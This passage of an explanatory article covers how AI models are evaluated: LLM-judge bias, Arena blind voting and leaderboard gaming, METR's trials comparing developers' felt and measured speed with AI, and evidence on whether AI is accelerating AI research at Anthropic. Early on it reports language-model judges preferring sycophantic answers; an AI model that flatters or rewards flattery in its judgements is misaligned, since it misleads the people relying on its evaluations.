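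Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that such judges preferred the sycophantic answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Model names can also sway these judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false labels shifted preference scores by up to 50 percentage points, with the name Claude raising scores and the name Gemini lowering them. But when eight judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), showing them the true model names slightly weakened their preference for their own answers. A judge can evidently favour its own writing without seeing a label, which is another reason to be cautious about results where GPT-5.1 helped judge itself.

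### What blind voting fixes

The best-known attempt to make vibe-testing fairer is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a launch announcement can't influence voters unless they recognize a model by its style. Voters also don't have to remember how last month's model performed, because they compare two answers to the same request.

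Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and takes account of how strong its opponents were. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B in a decisive vote is:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

In early September 2026, the top model had 1507 points and every model in the top ten had at least 1492, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary. A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of decisive votes. By the method used earlier for pass rates, an 80% chance of detecting that difference would take about 4,200 votes between the two models, so no individual could notice it by trying both.

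Blind comparison also helps when people's standards shift. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that voters had judged often in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair.

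The same voters became harsher over time, as far as network addresses can identify them, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. This increase in harshness remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for language, subject and difficulty labels, and it appeared even on easy requests in English. Harder requests therefore probably don't explain it, although the researchers had no access to the text of the requests. Most likely, people became harsher because better models had raised their expectations.

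In 2024, however, the stronger model in each pair kept winning the same share of the decisive votes. Voters had changed their minds about what was good enough but not about which answer was better. A user who says an unchanged assistant "used to be good" may therefore be reporting a real change in their own standard. Unlike a star rating, a side-by-side vote against a fixed older model would reveal this.

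### What blind voting leaves in place

Voters can reward an answer for its appearance. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, and lists and bold text also helped. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examined about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a site backed by the French government, and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning.

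Arena and other sites offer rankings with style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the statistical model so that the scores reflect other differences between the answers. In RSI Arena, style control reduced the spread between the best and worst of ten models from 365 points to 208. But the adjusted scores correlated no better with the models' benchmark results than the unadjusted ones did (0.72 and 0.73), and they still rose with answer length. A good model may write longer answers because it has more to say, and headings or lists can make a correct answer easier to use. Votes alone can't show whether length and formatting made an answer more useful or only made it look better.

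Changing the task may work better than adjusting the scores. *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, used short answers, gave its judges detailed criteria and required a reason for every preference. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. Since all three conditions differed from an ordinary voting site, it isn't clear which mattered most.

Easy requests are a related weakness, because when both models answer correctly, voters can only compare their style. Against GPT-OSS-20B on the original problems, for example, GPT-5.1 won 3% of the comparisons for the beginner and 91% for the advanced developer. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on who asked for it, so style must have decided most of these verdicts. Arena publishes a separate ranking for hard prompts, which reduces the problem, but voters may still be unable to check the answers they judge.

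*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data come from people who decided both to use the site and to vote. Their preferences may not match those of a hospital or a law firm choosing a model for its staff.

### The Llama 4 entry

Companies can also influence a ranking through the models they enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena's main site before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta then advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and that users could not download. The votes may have been a fair measure of what people saw on the site, but people were not voting on the version that Meta released to the public.

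At the time, Arena had no rule ensuring that the listed model matched the public one. It is also unclear how much companies gained by publishing only the best of several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports the simulated 100-point gain mentioned earlier, but also a gain of only about 50 points from testing twice as many variants. Its experiments on the real site are more informative. The researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, but the result for the identical copies does not depend on their judgement.

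Developers can also train on the kind of requests that Arena's visitors make. A model's win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when the same researchers raised the share of Arena data in its training from zero to 70%. The model improved little on other tasks. A model can therefore rank high on Arena because it is good at pleasing the site's visitors, without being much better at other work.

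Even so, Arena remains important. It began as a research project at Berkeley in 2023 and became a company in 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. The business is difficult, and Yupp, a rival with more than 1.3 million users, closed in March 2026, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (IT之家, 2026). Arena can use its revenue to collect more votes, but it also sells services to companies whose models it ranks.

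### What a trial can detect

Trying out a model is a good way to find out whether it follows instructions, explains things at the right level and suits a particular job. The user is the best authority on some of these questions, and existing benchmarks may not include the tasks that matter to them. A trial can also reveal a glaring failure in minutes. One bad answer shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens.

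Ordinary users can also recognise general progress, at least in large numbers. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who didn't know which model they were using found GPT-5.2 more useful than GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want to use it again. More than a year of development separates the two models, but one person's trial would probably have missed such a small difference in demand.

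Trying out a model can't establish that its answers are correct if the user lacks the knowledge or time to check them. The experiments on imitation and approval training are worrying because the evaluators thought they could tell whether answers were correct. A pleasant afternoon with a coding assistant also doesn't show that it saves time, since people can misjudge how fast they work.

A user who wants more than an impression can use Arena's method. They could write down 20 requests from their own work, have someone else collect answers from two models and remove the names, and then choose the better answer to each. If the models were equally good for this work, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur only about 4% of the time, so it would be reasonable evidence of a preference. A split of 14 to 6 or wider would occur about 12% of the time. But even a model the user would choose three times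 out of four in the long run would win at least 15 of the 20 comparisons only about 62% of the time, so an inconclusive result would not show that the models were equally good. The user would also have to check whether the preferred answers were true.

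## Trials that compared how fast people felt with how fast they were

In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some of their ordinary work with AI tools and some without, and logged the time each task took. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had shortened their tasks by 20%, but according to their logs, tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. AI tools have changed too much since then for the 19% slowdown to describe programmers today. The trial is still useful because it recorded an impression and a measurement for the same people doing the same work.

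### METR's 2025 trial

The developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

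Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished changes, which can rise without anyone getting more done. METR instead timed tasks that developers had written down before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result.

| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on task time |
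|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% interval for the measured result runs from 2% to 39% longer. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but the coin tosses had happened to give the AI condition slightly harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

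log(time taken) = a + b × AI + d × log(time forecast without AI) + error

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, so b compares times with and without access to AI on tasks that the developers had expected to be equally long. A b of about 0.17 corresponds to a 19% increase in time.

The forecasts were good enough to make this correction worthwhile. They correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times in both conditions, so the developers could tell a long task from a short one. But they misjudged the effect of AI. No developer did the same task both with and without AI, so to estimate the time saved, they had to compare each task with an imagined version of it.

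The measured result also relied on self-reports, because the developers logged their own hours. But accurately logging the time spent on one task is much easier than estimating how much time AI saved overall, and METR could check the logs against screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% measured by video length and 24% measured by the logs.

### Why the tasks took longer

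Becker and colleagues looked for evidence on 21 possible explanations. They found some support for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other ten.

One of the five was over-optimism. Nobody had to use AI, so a developer who noticed it was wasting time could have stopped. But the developers believed it was helping, which may have led them to use it too much.

The other four concern the work itself. The developers knew their code very well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves close to expert. The projects were big and complicated, averaging over a million lines of code. Much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down, so the AI didn't have it. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the result away. In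 the recordings, developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for each is limited. Splitting the data 21 ways leaves few tasks in each comparison, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison.

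The trial left unresolved one explanation that could also explain why developers misjudged their speed. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. People who finish a day less tired may conclude that they worked faster. They may also be happy to trade some speed for ease, in which case it was reasonable to keep using the tool even if they misjudged the time.

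### Criticism of the trial

A common objection is that the developers were still learning to use Cursor, which only 44% had used before. The programmer Simon Willison points out that a quarter of the participants were faster with AI, and he reads the result mainly as evidence of a steep learning curve. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was about 25% faster.

That example became weaker after publication, when a second developer told METR that they actually had over 100 hours of experience. This developer had been slower with AI, and the combined estimate for the two experienced users is roughly zero. The slowdown was also about the same whether or not developers had used Cursor before, and it remained when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, so a learning curve of a few days looks unlikely. A learning curve of several hundred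 hours is still possible, but two developers are too few to tell.

Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, objects to the statistics. The developers chose the order of their tasks after learning which ones allowed AI. They might have left the AI-allowed tasks for the end of the day, when they were tired, or learned something on one task that helped with the next. Recht argues that such effects make a precise estimate impossible, and that the regression wrongly assumes that errors are independent and that AI affects every developer equally.

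The assumption of a common effect is the smaller problem, because random assignment lets the regression estimate an average effect even if developers differ. Task order is a bigger problem, and Becker and colleagues concede that they could not rule out its influence. They also tried a method that treats the 16 developers as a sample from a larger group, which widened the interval somewhat. An interval that starts at 2% does not have to widen much to include zero. METR has released the data, and its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) cites an economist's replication of the statistics, but recalculating the results can't remove an effect of task order.

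It is therefore uncertain whether AI slowed these developers down or made little difference. There is much stronger evidence that they overestimated its help. Even if work took only 2% longer with AI, at the favourable end of the interval, their estimate was off by 22 percentage points. Recht, who doubts the measured figure, also concludes that people are far too optimistic about the gains.

The trial covered a small, unusual group. Becker and colleagues say that AI could well have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. They cite an experiment in which programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI.

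### Felt and measured gains in other trials

Two experiments from May 2026 found the same kind of over-optimism in short tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, simple tasks took 86 seconds with AI, about twice the 43 seconds people had predicted. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted, while predictions for unaided work were accurate. AI saved about 26 seconds on difficult tasks in the second experiment, but no time on easy ones.

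These were predictions, so they are comparable to the developers' 24% forecast and don't show what people believe after using the tool. *The efficiency-gain illusion* also covers effort. People correctly predicted how much effort a task would take with AI, but they overestimated how much it would take without AI. This error in the baseline made AI look more helpful than it was.

The error can also go the other way. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes an early controlled experiment in which participants underestimated how much GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had helped them. So nobody can correct a self-report by subtracting the 39-point gap between perceived and measured speed in METR's trial.

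*Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, September 2026) tested Figma Make, a tool that builds interactive designs from written requests, and found a real time saving that depended on the user's job. The researchers work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. Fifty product designers and fifty product managers made the same three changes to a social media app, and half of each group had the tool. A moderator stopped the clock only after checking that the result matched a reference picture.

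Among people who finished, those with the tool took about 20% less time and rated the tasks 16% easier. Product managers accounted for most of the saving. The designers' overall saving was not statistically significant, and they were faster only on the most complex task. These comparisons may be biased because they include only people who finished, and the tool may have affected who did. The trial also can't show whether people misjudged their speed, because they rated how easy the tasks were rather than estimating how much time they saved.

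Time to completion can miss problems that appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents made people more accurate on an initial task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code. The agents did not make them more accurate when they had to extend the code. People still preferred working with the agents.

In reviews of the literature, the size of the reported gain depends on how researchers measured it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review from November, finds positive results most often in studies that ask developers for their impressions, and neutral or negative results more often in objective measurements. *Vibe Coding* (2026) puts self-reported and vendor-reported gains at the top of the range and independent measurements at the bottom, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. That gap is too large to reflect misperception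 alone, since the studies also differed in tools, tasks and people.

### The follow-up and its missing data

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when many developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Interval |
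|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, the returning developers went from being slower with AI to being faster. Their tools had improved, but they had also spent months learning to use them, and six of the original 16 developers did not return. The intervals for both later estimates include zero. METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because some tasks and people never entered the trial.

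Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. They probably expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

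For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours unaided, and AI halves the time on five of them and does nothing for the rest. AI then cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the remaining six take 12 hours without AI and 11 with it, a saving of 8%. The coin toss still allows a fair estimate of the saving on those six tasks, but that estimate is too low for all ten.

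More data went missing after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the average time without AI looks shorter than it should.

Recording how long each task took had also become difficult. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no obvious way to divide that time between them. Counting all of it toward both tasks would hide the benefit of doing them at once.

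METR concludes that its estimates are probably too low and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Its conclusion depends partly on the developers' own expectations, which had been badly wrong in the first trial. If AI would not really have helped with the tasks they withheld, the bias would be smaller.

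A re-analysis of METR's released data offers some support for those expectations. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a time saving of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the others. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimenting, partly because it gave a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty.

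TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable cases in the data, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This figure is a useful indication of how much selection could matter, but the assumptions determine it, and TFD does not offer it as a best guess.

### Timing people when few will work without AI

The follow-up ran into a general problem with using unaided work as a baseline. As people come to rely on a tool, fewer agree to work without it, and those who do are less typical. The baseline may also shift among those who agree, because developers who use AI for a long time may lose some of their unaided skill, as Becker and colleagues note. A later trial could then find a larger benefit because people had become slower without AI, even if they were no faster with it.

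METR is considering several other designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay. These would make it easier to persuade people to give up AI for a while, but they would cost more per hour, and a few intensive days may not resemble ordinary work.

Another option is to give everyone the same task, as Figma did, so that participants can't withhold the work they most want help with. But they then work without the familiar code and unwritten knowledge that seem to have mattered so much in 2025, so a fixed task may show how AI helps newcomers but reveal little about how it helps experts.

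METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even fewer people would volunteer for a trial that might take away their AI tools completely. The result would also be less precise, because a few fast programmers in the same group could distort a comparison between two groups drawn from only 57 people. In the existing design, a fast programmer has little effect on the comparison because each developer works both with and without AI.

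*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody would have to work without AI, and testing each new model on about 50 tasks would cost around $10,000. However, the comparison would not measure the gain over unaided work. The tasks would also need regular replacement, because people stop doing by hand whatever the new model does well. Fifty tasks may be too few, since METR's 246 tasks gave a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide.

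Testing agents on their own requires no human volunteers. It measures what the agent can complete, but not how long a person spends instructing it and checking its work.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code sessions from the real work of seven METR technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member had spent. The estimated speedup ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

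METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit, partly because they cover only work that people chose to do with AI. Someone who is four times faster during four hours of coding, and then spends four hours in meetings, is only 2.5 times faster over the day. The language model also tended to give longer times than people did when METR checked it on 34 examples. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up, every answer was below the calculated figure. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a similar warning about its own estimate from language-model judges.

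The person with the highest figure ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they may not have captured some of the benefit of running several agents at once. The transcripts can't show whether running more agents caused the higher figure or whether the extra work was worth doing.

People also change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day on documents and four on software changes, and takes an hour to finish one of either. If AI halves the time for a software change and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, daily output goes from four documents and four changes to four documents and eight changes.

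The old day's output would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's output would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. The increase in value lies between the two. If value is √(documents × changes), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 41%. When AI cuts the time for each software change from five hours to one, the same three measures give 67%, 200% and 124%.

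The transcript method uses the new work, so it tends to give the highest figure. METR sampled eight software changes by one person, who would not have done three and a half of them without AI. The ranking of the three measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each kind of task and plan their day accordingly. The developers in the 2025 trial did not know this, and METR accepts that such mistakes could reverse the order.

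Questionnaires are the cheapest option and don't require anyone to give up AI, but they rely on the kind of estimate that the 2025 developers got wrong. METR still hopes that careful wording, combined with records of how people spend their time, could make the answers useful. It has since surveyed technical workers about the value AI adds to their work (METR, 2026).

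## Staff surveys as evidence that AI speeds up AI research

Misjudging how much AI helps matters more at a company that develops AI than at one that only uses it. A developer uses its current models to help build the next ones, so a real speed-up could compound, and outsiders would have less time to examine each generation before the next one arrived. Anthropic's safety policy therefore includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets this threshold if its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause.

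In early November 2026, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Based on evidence METR published the same week, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Early evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research came partly from staff surveys. Staff use the newest models before anyone else, but they have to estimate how their work would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial got that kind of estimate wrong.

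### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR asked how much faster AI made them and, in three differently worded questions, how much AI raised the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question.

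METR had expected the gain in speed to be higher than the gain in value, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. One of its examples is an academic who builds a small website. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work without AI, and the other 4 using AI to build a website that would have taken her 84 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 36 + 84 = 120 hours, so AI has tripled her speed. But she would never have spent 84 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much to her project as 6 hours of her usual work, her week's output is worth 42 hours of that work instead of 40, a gain of 5%.

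Value is more relevant to safety policy, but it is harder to judge. METR asked people how long it would have taken them to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first question should answer "half" to the second. METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers, which suggests that many people did not have a settled figure in mind.

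METR recruited participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have thought more about AI than most, or hold stronger views on it. A larger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the gap between felt and measured speed in the 2025 trial, and METR weakly favours the view that knowing this made their answers more accurate. But they may have overcorrected, or they may do work in which AI helps less, and the survey results don't show which explanation is right.

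Participants also estimated, looking back a year, that their gain in value in March 2025 was 1.3x. METR's first trial was running at about that time. Its result doesn't refute the estimate, because the trial involved mostly different people doing different work, but it is a reason not to accept the estimate as a measurement.

To check the highest answers, METR reviewed the seven people who had reported a gain of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had published work that METR could examine, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described their AI agents as doing things that METR doubted agents could do. Another person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two had given too little detail to judge.

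This check is more useful than another question about consistency because it compares some of the answers with the work itself. But it covered only the extreme answers, and METR still thinks averages as high as the survey's are plausible.

### The polls in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's cards have included staff polls on productivity. By METR's count, the polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the poll for Claude Mythos Preview, run on the messaging service Slack, had 130.

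With so few respondents, one answer can change the mean a great deal. The 16 estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% to a 700% gain, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. Removing the highest estimate would lower the mean to about 115%.

For Mythos Preview, the typical answer was a fourfold gain. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it, because "fourfold" could mean at least two very different things. It could mean that the tasks employees now do would take four times as long without AI, which could be true even if the gain in value is small, as with the researcher's website. Or it could mean that AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour.

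The essay calls a fourfold gain in that stronger sense very unlikely and gives a low-confidence guess of about 1.55x. Anthropic did not claim that its progress had quadrupled either. According to the Mythos card, the acceleration was "well short" of a sustained doubling of overall progress. Anthropic later published more about the poll in the card for Opus 4.7.

### A survey used to rule out a risk

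Anthropic has also used a staff survey to argue that a model could not yet do a researcher's job. In its February 2026 risk report, the company rated the risk that Opus 4.6 would cause a catastrophe by automating research as very low. The model scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests for this risk, so the company relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

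METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* objects that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees that the survey was one of its main inputs for deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, and it introduced the key question as being about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

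Five of the 16 employees did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then said that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

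The way Anthropic followed up matters more than the miscount. It went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, so revised answers could move the result only toward lower risk. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and found no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence other than the survey, including its own tests and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported the model automating AI research. It also thought the survey's question was too narrow, because research could speed up enormously before AI could replace anyone completely, for example if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

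### METR's assessment of November 2026

Instead of asking people how much faster they work, a company can measure how fast its models improve. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

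METR staff had meanwhile spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

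The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make choices in its analysis, such as what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

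The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to 1.9. Adding them also makes it harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. But in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum contributor redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

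METR's baseline period may have been unusual. If Anthropic's progress was slow before late 2025, a return to a normal rate would look like an acceleration. Anthropic's policy uses a stricter baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, so doubling the rate of METR's baseline period would not necessarily meet the policy's standard.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. As Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work.

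### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster rate of progress doesn't show what caused it. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models. It thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people involved. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

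If the rate has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the baseline. With the 1.4 estimate, the same share gives only about 1.3 times. METR called its judgement of AI's share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it too. One researcher said they were trying far more ideas because AI had removed a day or two of work from each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

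In informal Slack polls that October, staff used emoji to vote on how much Anthropic's most capable internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with a twofold gain for the company, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't make a long training run finish sooner.

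Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, tries to connect the two figures. Models improve partly because developers use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find better methods. If the growth in training compute has not sped up, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If finding better methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of the work. Researchers would then have to do 4 to 9 times as much work (2² to 3²). Good ideas also become harder to find once the easy ones are used up, so Cotra raises the current estimate to perhaps 10 times as much work, which she notes is close to what staff report.

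The agreement only weakly supports either figure, because another reasonable model gives a different result. Thomas Kwa, also of METR, cites a formula in which research speed is proportional to researchers' work to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power held constant, doubling the speed takes only 3.5 times the work, and a twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast. The two models don't cover exactly the same things, but their results differ too much for an emoji poll to confirm METR's estimate.

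### What outsiders cannot check

METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic could remove non-public information before publication. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR says the evidence it could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

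Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend, which is compatible with anything from a slight acceleration to a nearly threefold one. They cannot examine much of the evidence that persuaded METR to settle on a figure of about two, or check its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The assessment is far better evidence than a staff poll, because METR saw measurements and compared them with a stated baseline, but people without METR's access cannot rerun it.

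Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models for the work. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

### Counting code

Records of finished work don't depend on people's impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged (accepted into a project's shared code) eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) also found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so changes in who works at the company can't fully explain the increase.

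Eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa estimates the difference with a standard economic model:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If β is one half and AI helps only with code, multiplying the code by 8 multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. The answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved many hours from coding to other work, so eight times the code implies that coding speed rose more than eightfold.

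The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before, but AI may use more lines for the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 reduces the increase in code from eight times to 4.4 times, and the estimate of research output to about twice the old level. Staff may also use AI to produce code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include charting the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check.

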